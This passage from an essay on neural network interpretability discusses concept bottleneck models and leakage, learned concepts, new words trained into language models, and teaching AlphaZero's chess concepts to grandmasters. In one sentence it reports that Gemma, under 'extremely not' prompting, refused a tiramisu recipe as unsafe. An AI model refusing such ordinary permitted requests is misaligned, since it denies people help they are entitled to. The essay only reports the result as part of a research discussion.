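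Passing many tests is a good reason to trust an account, but a weaker reason to think that no other account could pass them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit a single circuit, and several circuits can fit a single algorithm. Current methods of explanation therefore don't always lead to one answer.

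Some of these differences may not matter. Sun and Toneva consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this without first working out the algorithms, they make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, then compare the networks' internal activity. If a variant of the first network resembles the second network as closely as it resembles the first, the two networks probably work in the same way. A score of 1 means that the method detects no difference between the two networks.

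The researchers tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built some networks to sort the list first and others to count the numbers and look for duplicates. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method also worked on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so someone still has to interpret at least one of the networks.

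The score of 0.43 suggests that whether two accounts agree can depend on how much detail we include. A network that sorts upwards and one that sorts downwards do the same thing at a coarse level but differ in the details. We can also correctly describe the clock network as adding angles or as multiplying particular matrices. If a network runs the clock and the pizza side by side, an account of only one algorithm is true but incomplete. But if one researcher claims that a network uses only the clock and another claims that it uses only the pizza, they can't both be right, and they can settle the matter by checking whether the network's scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

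## Explanations in concepts people already hold

The explanation of the network that adds angles makes sense only to people who know some trigonometry. On one view, interpretability always depends on prior knowledge in this way, because interpreting a model's output means linking it to ideas one already has. Critics of black box models rely on this view when they ask for outputs that connect to principles people hold. Their demand can be weak or strong, and its strongest form has consequences that few of them would want.

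### Familiar words, useful knowledge and existing beliefs

In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and many doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach at all. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found evidence that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Imagine that a network had found the pattern first. It predicts that a patient's ulcer will come back, and a doctor of the time receives one of these explanations:

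| Explanation | Uses familiar words | Fits the doctor's knowledge and goals | Agrees with what the doctor believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 4,817 was highly active | No | No | No |
| The patient's surname has eight letters | Yes | No | No |
| The patient has a bacterial infection in the stomach | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patient is under stress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weakest version of the demand is that an explanation should use familiar words. The surname explanation does this, but a doctor couldn't act on it. A stronger version also requires the explanation to connect to the person's background knowledge and goals. The bacterial explanation meets this version because doctors knew how to look for an infection and that antibiotics might cure one.

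The strongest version requires an explanation to agree with what the person already believes. It rejects the correct explanation, bacteria, and accepts stress even if the network ignored stress. By this standard, nobody could discover that they were wrong by interpreting a model. Every nonintuitive rule would count as uninterpretable, even the asthma rule, which the Pittsburgh team understood well enough to see that it was dangerous. When an explanation contradicts a person's beliefs, that is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that interpretation has failed.

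The two stronger versions are not completely distinct, because background knowledge consists of beliefs. They differ in that the doctor can use some beliefs, such as those about how infections respond to antibiotics, to understand an explanation that overturns others.

### What an output means and how it came about

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) argues in detail for something like the middle version. He distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same thing. An explanation describes the process that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning to someone who has to make a decision. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the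 car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

His medical example is a program that advises doctors on antibiotics. It estimates that a patient's respiratory infection has a 5 to 10 percent chance of being bacterial, and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list each symptom's weight and show how the weights add up to that estimate. An interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, could have unpleasant side effects, and promote resistance when used unnecessarily, which harms other people.

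Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store both the exact details of what they see and its gist, and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. Finding the gist can take expertise. Suppose one program for detecting malicious online behaviour is right 52.4 percent of the time and another is right 26.7 percent of the time. A novice would choose the first. A computer scientist who knows that the two categories are equally common would see that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer from the second would make it right 73.3 percent of the time. The novice can follow this reasoning and change their mind, so an interpretation can use what people already know to correct their mistaken beliefs.

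However, Broniatowski justifies interpretations by the system's purpose rather than by how it works, so they can be wrong. In another of his examples, a program rejects a rental applicant, and the interpretation is that a person with no rental history is a risk. The applicant can then build up a history, but this won't help if the program rejected them for another reason, however sensible the interpretation sounded. Someone with access to the program's equation could check that rental history made the largest contribution, but that requires what Broniatowski calls an explanation. Although his two categories are distinct, people often need an explanation to know whether to trust an interpretation.

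Other researchers have asked which ideas people use to make sense of behaviour. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, drew on psychological research into how we explain one another's actions. They illustrate three of these everyday concepts with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall:

- **How the actor represents the world.** The car's software classified a 20 km/h speed sign as a 50 km/h sign.
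- **What caused that representation.** Debris was covering the camera.
- **What else affected the outcome.** The car hit a bump that its software could not detect. Without the bump, the software would still have misread the sign, but the car would not have crashed.

People also understand each cause by comparing it with a case in which it was different, such as a drive on the same road with a clean camera. If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people may fill the gap with a wrong guess. Someone who heard only about the misread sign might conclude that the software can't read signs, and never think of cleaning the camera. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide variety of explanation methods and found that each left out at least one part.

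Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives a person a mental model of the system that further observations don't contradict. The definition allows for surprises, because people can revise their model when it fails. It deliberately leaves out correctness, because people rarely have a way to verify it completely. A false explanation could therefore succeed until someone observed something that contradicted it. Jacovi and colleagues also warn that people, even AI experts, tend to imagine human-like minds in machines. Familiar concepts make an explanation easier to understand, but some of them may not fit a neural network.

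A commenter on John Wentworth's post about labels distinguished a real tree, the English word "tree" and a program's idea of a tree, and argued that interpretability depends on how close the program's idea is to one's own concept, not how close it is to reality. On this view, a detector that makes the same mistakes about trees as its user is highly interpretable. The commenter accepted this, but thought such a match would be a kind of deception because the system would be catering to the user's mistakes. That seems right, so closeness to our concepts can't be the only thing we want from an explanation.

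### Replacing one explanation with another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, require only that an interpretation be more understandable than what came before it. They argue that neural networks can be explained. Someone can list a network's units and connections and describe how signals pass through them from input to output, just as biologists explain how a cell makes a protein by describing its parts and what they do. A bigger network needs a longer explanation, which is harder to understand but is still an explanation. They write that "you can explain things you cannot understand", because understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation.

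On their account, interpreting an explanation means turning it into another that is easier to understand. For example, an explanation of a network that classifies breast tissue might mention a variable v throughout. Someone who learns that v stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray can replace v with those words, producing a new explanation. People can also interpret an explanation by restricting it to one patient, replacing it with an approximation, or finding a shorter route to the same conclusion.

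Erasmus and colleagues' account conflicts with Broniatowski's. His example of an interpretation is "Take the car to a mechanic," but this doesn't explain why the light came on, so on their account it would not count as an interpretation. They also set no fixed standard for how familiar the concepts must be, so a shorter proof could be an interpretation even if it introduced a concept the reader had to learn first.

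This makes their definition more permissive than the one the black box complaint relies on. Familiar concepts still matter, because substituting "white tissue" for v helps only people who know what white tissue on an X-ray is. But under this definition, an explanation can also become more understandable by teaching the person something. The definition's weakness is that almost any improvement counts as interpretation, even cutting a million-page explanation to half a million pages, which would hardly help anyone understand it.

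### Looking for a known concept in a trained network

Two methods are meant to connect networks to concepts that people choose. Researchers use *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV) to look for a concept in a network that has already been trained. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, presents it as a way to answer questions about a model's decisions in terms of high-level concepts, which researchers specify with examples.

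*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, considers a network that recognises doctors in photographs. Nobody trained it to recognise women, but we might want to know whether the concept "woman" affects its answers. The method has five steps:

1. Collect photographs of women, and other photographs for comparison.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activity in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction that leads most directly from the comparison side to the "woman" side is the concept activation vector.
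4. For each photograph of a doctor, use backpropagation to calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the score for "doctor".
5. Report the share of photographs for which the score would rise. Repeat the process with different comparison photographs, to check that the result isn't due to chance.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the vector for "woman" is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph, the score for "doctor" changes at a rate of 1 with the first neuron and −2 with the second. A step towards "woman" changes the score at a rate of (0.6 × 1) + (0.8 × −2) = −1, so it makes "doctor" less likely. If such a step lowered the score for 90 photographs out of 100 and raised it for the other 10, the TCAV score would be 0.1. We would have reason to suspect that the network treats being a woman as evidence against being a doctor.

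*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) offers evidence that the vectors correspond to the intended concepts, and applies the method to standard image classifiers and a medical system. But the vector depends on the examples chosen, so if most of the photographs of women were taken indoors, it might partly represent being indoors. The network may also have no direction that separates the concept cleanly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to read 112 properties of birds from an ordinary network using linear classifiers like the one in step 3, and got 9.3 percent of them wrong. They wrote that even an accurate reading would be "suggestive but fraught", because it is unclear how to change one concept inside such a network without disturbing others.

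### Predicting the concepts first

Koh and colleagues instead made the network predict the concepts. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network estimates properties that people have chosen, and another part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit for each property, then adding a penalty for getting the properties wrong. The design returns to the older practice of specifying intermediate stages, as in VaMoRs, except that each stage is learned.

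Here is an invented example with two species and three properties. A male red-winged blackbird has red shoulder patches, and a male Brewer's blackbird has yellow eyes. Let the scores be

red-winged = black body + 3 × red patch

Brewer's = black body + 2 × yellow eye

and suppose that the bird's shoulder is in shadow.

| | Model's estimate | After a person corrects the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0.9 | 0.9 |
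| Red patch | 0.1 | 1 |
| Yellow eye | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score for red-winged blackbird | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Score for Brewer's blackbird | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The model first classifies the bird as a Brewer's blackbird. A birdwatcher who looks closely, sees some red and corrects that one estimate gets the right answer and learns why the model was wrong, in terms found in any field guide. Koh and colleagues point out that such a correction shows what the model would do, not what causes what in the world. For example, swelling might help a model grade arthritis even if reducing the swelling would leave the arthritis unchanged.

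They tested three ways of training such a model on 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In *independent* training, the second part learns from the true properties. In *sequential* training, it learns from the first part's estimates. In *joint* training, both parts learn together to minimise

error on the species + λ × total error on the properties,

where λ sets how much the properties matter.

| Training | Species wrong | Properties wrong |
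|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out afterwards) |

Using the named properties therefore lowered accuracy on birds by between two and seven percentage points. On X-rays of arthritic knees, with ten properties that radiologists use, sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten properties reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a program, not a radiologist, made the corrections by supplying the recorded values, so the experiment simulated a person who always agrees with the records.

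Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against its own kind of background during training, and they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. Many species share a property such as a red wing, so the property appears against many backgrounds, and the background is a less useful cue for it. This is good evidence that requiring a network to use human concepts can change what it relies on, although the bottleneck models still got nearly half the birds wrong and so were still relying on the wrong things fairly often.

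An early sign of trouble also appeared when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for X-rays with a very small λ. Replacing the model's estimates with the true values made its grades slightly *worse*. The second part of the model had learned to use the estimates in some way that didn't match their names.

### When a score holds more than its name

Researchers call this problem leakage. A concept's score leaks if it carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose a model gives "red patch" a score of 0.80 for one species and 0.90 for another. Anyone would read both scores as meaning that the bird has a red patch, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. Joint training encourages leakage for the same reason that it turned the "sprinkler" node into "sprinkler or hose" in the earlier example.

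*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised the doubt early, using saliency maps in which the score for a concept such as leg colour depended on the whole bird. Such maps can mislead, but Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) have since investigated the problem in much more detail in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the same photo collection as Koh and colleagues.

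They first tested how well classifiers could identify a bird's species using only the named properties that a person had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5 percent of the birds, while published accuracies for concept models are commonly above 70 percent. The records are noisy, since only one person labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no label can't express that a wing is slightly red. So 37.5 percent isn't a strict limit, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

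Part of the explanation is how researchers prepare the labels. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even when its wings were out of view. These new labels match the original ones for only about 82 percent of photograph-property pairs. Koh's model got about 97 percent of the new labels right, so it must often have been recognising the species and supplying its typical properties. Its low error rate is therefore weaker evidence that the concepts were sound than it had seemed.

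Saralajew and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers depended on the concept scores. They compared an ordinary bottleneck model with a *concept embedding model*, a popular variant that has a list of numbers as well as a score for each concept and uses both to reach its answer. They trained both on the original labels, then trained simple classifiers to identify species from the models' scores.

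| | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its concept scores | Accuracy from scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The embedding model loses 15 percentage points of accuracy when a classifier has only its scores, so someone reading those scores would miss much of the basis for its answers. The bottleneck model loses only one point, but its rounded scores identify many more birds than the true labels do. Either its scores are more consistent than the human records, or they depend on the species in ways that the scores' names don't suggest.

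To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each score could use. These models learned from the majority-vote labels:

| Area that each score can use | Properties right | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

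Replacing the whole picture with small patches removed much more information about the species than about the properties. Joint training restored some of the species information. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent, but the share of properties the model got right fell from 90 to 71 percent. The researchers caution that they also had to change the network when they changed the patch size, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of patch size.

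Even with small patches, a score could depend on the wrong part of the bird. Under majority-vote labels, the scores for body, wing and tail properties often came from the head. These labels are the same for every bird of a species, and the head is a good guide to the species, so a model can use it to predict any property. Using the original labels reduced this problem considerably. The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each property described. In the embedding model, the property's score dropped by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases.

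These results weaken the case for corrections by people. If the "curved beak" score reflects the species, a birdwatcher who corrects it after looking at the beak is changing a number that the rest of the model uses as evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, however. Koh and colleagues measured real improvements from corrections, but they called their bird results optimistic because the experiment assumed that all birds of a species share the same properties. Leakage isn't always harmful, since a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need other information to be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues want people to identify that information before they credit the concepts with the result.

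Leakage also shows why an explanation in familiar concepts has to be faithful to the model as well as plausible. If a score labeled "curved beak" depends on the bird's head, birdwatchers can link the score to a concept they know and want without learning what the model did.

### Concepts that the network supplies

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) makes use of the extra information in concept embeddings. Suppose an embedding model learns to recognise pictures of meals that contain vegetables. Its list of numbers for "contains vegetables" may also distinguish onions from carrots, though nobody labelled either. Hill and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on those lists, treat each feature it finds as a possible sub-concept, and name it by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. They then train a new model with both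 levels of concept, so that a person can correct "vegetables" or just "onions". Their tests, which included a user study, suggest that people can make sense of the sub-concepts and that correcting them improves accuracy. Naming the hidden information lets people inspect some of the leakage, but it does not ensure that the score for onions depends on the onions in the picture.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) dropped the fixed list of concepts. Its network learns its own concepts, and by design their contributions add up exactly to the score for each answer. In one picture, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus". The method also divides each concept's activity exactly among the pixels that produced it. Some of the concepts, such as a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face, had no match in a standard set of human labels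 for parts of objects. People can easily recognise a mast, so a list written in advance may leave out concepts that its authors already have.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that naming a learned concept is subjective, so explanations built on such names are hard to trust. They would rather build the answer from features that are interpretable from the start, which in their experiments are pixels. The network calculates a weight for every pixel, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. This gives an exact account of the last step, but one version classified pictures of simple shapes very accurately even though the areas it highlighted were little better than chance. Networks with a more suitable design highlighted the right shapes. Even then, a map of pixels shows where the evidence is, and people still have to work out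 which property of that area matters. Explanations based on concepts were meant to identify that property.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked people to judge the concepts, and report that users found theirs more interpretable than those from earlier methods. Such ratings are useful but can miss leakage. Suppose researchers show people the photographs that score highest for "red wing" and ask what the birds have in common. If the score really depends on the heads of red-winged species, most of the photographs will still show red wings, and people will rate the concept as clear. Showing people which pixels produced the score, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do, makes this mistake easier to catch. Researchers could test for the mistake directly by blurring the wings and checking whether the score falls.

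## Concepts that people do not yet have

People can recognise a ship's mast as soon as they see which pixels a network is using. But a network may also rely on a pattern that nobody has noticed or named. Describing that pattern only with familiar concepts would mean using the nearest available word, which could be wrong.

Chemists once made this mistake with oxygen, a case the philosopher Thomas Kuhn discussed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the 1770s, most chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that a flame in a closed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more of it. When Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly, he concluded that it was air with very little phlogiston, and called it "dephlogisticated air". This description used concepts he already had and fitted what he saw, but phlogiston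 doesn't exist. Antoine Lavoisier came to see the gas as a distinct part of ordinary air that combines with whatever is burning. This explained why metals gain weight when heated in air, which is puzzling if they are giving something off.

Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing involves recognising both that it exists and what it is. Priestley had collected oxygen but lacked the right concept for it. An interpretability researcher could likewise measure a feature but lack the concept needed to describe it correctly.

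### An argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that researchers invent words for such cases. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. To understand or control a machine, people therefore have to communicate concepts to it and learn concepts from it.
3. Existing words are misleading for this purpose, because people assume that they have their usual meanings.
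4. New words can refer to unfamiliar concepts at a useful level of detail, and people can combine them with words they already know.
5. So researchers should develop new words for the concepts that people and machines don't share.

Hewitt and colleagues assume the first premise and illustrate it with the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have come from a general concept that nobody yet understands. But one move can't establish this, because a program can also surprise people just by calculating further ahead than they can.

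Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a neuron that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name can lead people to assume that the neuron responds to irony or faint praise as they would. Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M, for "machine", to the word "sentiment" as a reminder that the model's concept may differ from the human one.

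The fourth premise is that a useful word conveys neither too much detail nor too little. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around someone's table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete account of a network's circuits to the word for the chairs, and tests of its inputs and outputs to "thing". They want words with a level of detail between the two.

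One objection is that people can explain a new idea using old words. Lavoisier could have described oxygen as "the part of the air that combines with burning metals". Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but point out that it could be long and cumbersome. If we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one, we would struggle to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to invent words, but it implies only that understanding AI with our existing vocabulary would be slow and awkward, which is weaker than the claim in their title.

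They also acknowledge that having a word for a concept doesn't guarantee that we understand it. The concept must be within reach, which they explain using the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what the learner can do with help from someone more capable. A new word is useful to people only if its concept is in that zone.

### Training a word into a language model

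A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues give the word its own embedding and use the word in a set of prompts. Each prompt has a preferred answer that fits the word's intended meaning and a rejected answer that doesn't. Backpropagation then adjusts the new embedding to make the preferred answers more likely. All the model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

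One of their words was supposed to mean "diverse". They tested it by asking Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69 percent chance of finding the right number within ten guesses. Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance within a hundred guesses. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses far more varied. Another word helped Gemma write answers of a requested length, which it had never done on the test questions without the word.

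After those two experiments, which taught a model a human concept, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. They had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma's average score was 3.8 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word. In one "extremely not" answer, Gemma refused to provide a tiramisu recipe because it might be unsafe. The model could therefore combine the word with "not", although nobody had trained it to. But the difference in scores was modest, and the researchers still had to read the answers to find out what Gemma rated highly.

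Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each. They measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the examples:

(score with the word − normal score) ÷ (score of the examples − normal score)

They also asked the model to describe what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put the summary into prompts in place of the word. They did the same with single-word synonyms that the model suggested. Here are five of the seven concepts:

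| Concept | New word | Summary of the model's descriptions | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an early, informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which is 65 percent of the way to the training average. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models as if it meant "brief" but doesn't mean that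 to people.

This example also shows a limit of the test. A description can have the right effect on the model when put into a prompt and still mislead anyone who reads it as a definition.

The seven concepts are also ones that people already have. A later experiment used one they don't have, namely answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt contained a word trained for this purpose, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples. A person could use that word to get such answers without knowing what they have in common.

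### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a network's unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and its search procedure explores how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

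They represented each concept as a direction in the activity of one of the network's layers. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position and compared it with worse lines that its search had considered. Then they looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. Suppose a layer has two neurons and we look at two steps:

| | Activity at step 1 | Activity at step 2 |
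|---|---|---|
| Preferred line | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Worse line | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

With the direction (1, 0), the preferred line scores 3 and 2, and the worse line scores 1 and 1. The direction (1, −1) would also separate them, but the method favours directions whose entries have a small total, ignoring signs. These tend to use few neurons, so it would choose (1, 0). Nobody has to specify the concept in advance, but the method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction.

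Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. Next, they tested whether a much earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. Before training, this student chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the concepts they plotted, the student improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

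The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates survived both filters. This is a reasonable but indirect measure of novelty, because it relies on the games people have played, as AlphaZero represents them, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in games.

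The teaching had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

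| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The published table gives the last player's final score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. On that reading, the four players together improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

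In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, White would have been losing. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score improved from zero to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and admit that this may not capture it fully.

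All four players improved, but this is weak evidence by itself. If the teaching had done nothing and each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much an average might vary by chance, and the counts they report imply that it must be at least 0.3. Even then, a gain of 0.85 would be hard to attribute to chance if the concepts were 13 independent tests. But the scores came from only four people, and a player having a better day would have done better on several concepts at once.

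A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They had checked for a similar problem with the student network by also training it on random positions, but they didn't run that comparison with people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in an earlier version of the study that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, so the scores may also have missed some learning.

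Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite this study as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable. Schut and colleagues more cautiously call it a proof of concept. The study does make it more plausible that people can learn from networks, because some of the world's best players began choosing moves they had previously missed. It is still unclear whether they had learned AlphaZero's concepts or had only become more inclined to play unusual moves, as AlphaZero does.

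### Whether every computation has a short account

New words can help only if there is a regularity for them to name. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a reason to doubt that there always is. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, he observes that people know a lot about how to build neural networks but have no general scientific picture of what happens inside them. He looks for such a picture by studying much simpler systems that can still learn.

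Some of these are cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. According to Bernstein's (2026) review, Wolfram's essay concludes that learning may consist of sampling many abstract computations and refining those that seem slightly useful. Wolfram Media's description of the essay likewise presents machine learning as "less about hidden design and more about sampling complexity". If a computation survives training just because it happens to help, it needn't have any tidy organisation for people to discover.

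A simple automaton that Wolfram calls Rule 30 shows how complicated the available computations can be. Each cell is 0 or 1. To update a cell, we first check whether the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1. If either is, the new value is the opposite of the left-hand neighbour, and otherwise it is a copy of the left-hand neighbour. Starting with a single 1, we get:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
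| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The middle column of Rule 30's output begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram uses the term *computational irreducibility* for cases where there is no faster way to find the result than running every step, and he thinks many simple rules behave this way. Rule 30 is easy to state, like the rule in the Collatz conjecture, but this doesn't give us a short explanation of why a particular cell a million steps later is 1. If an important part of a network worked like this, inventing a vocabulary for it would not help us explain it.

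Explanatory optimists, who think people can understand whatever matters to a network's behaviour, can reply that they don't need a shortcut through every step. Temperature, for example, is enough to predict when the water in Weinberg's glass will freeze. A network could likewise contain a lot of irreducible detail that makes little difference to its outputs.

Optimists can also point out that training keeps computations that succeed at a task, and many tasks have a structure that a successful network may need to reflect. The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 started with random weights and ended up using trigonometry. In a less artificial example, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. That would be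 surprising if learning only accumulated arbitrary computations that happened to work.

Evidence from another chess network is less encouraging. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". Tests for familiar concepts can't show whether the deeper layers use concepts that people could learn but haven't yet, or whether no short description of those layers exists.

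Wolfram's models show that a system can learn without anything that resembles a design, so we can't assume that every successful network has a neat explanation. But they don't show how much of a large network is like this. The optimists' examples may be unusually easy to explain, because addition and chess have exact rules, while a network trained on human writing may have learned much messier things.

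### From "already hold" to "could come to hold"

It is more reasonable to require that an explanation use concepts people could learn than to limit it to concepts they already have. Under the stricter requirement, chemists would have had to keep describing oxygen in terms of phlogiston, and a network that relies on an unnamed pattern would be uninterpretable by definition. If explanations can use new concepts, critics who call such a network a black box have to show that people can't learn the pattern, or that learning it would take more time and effort than they can spare.

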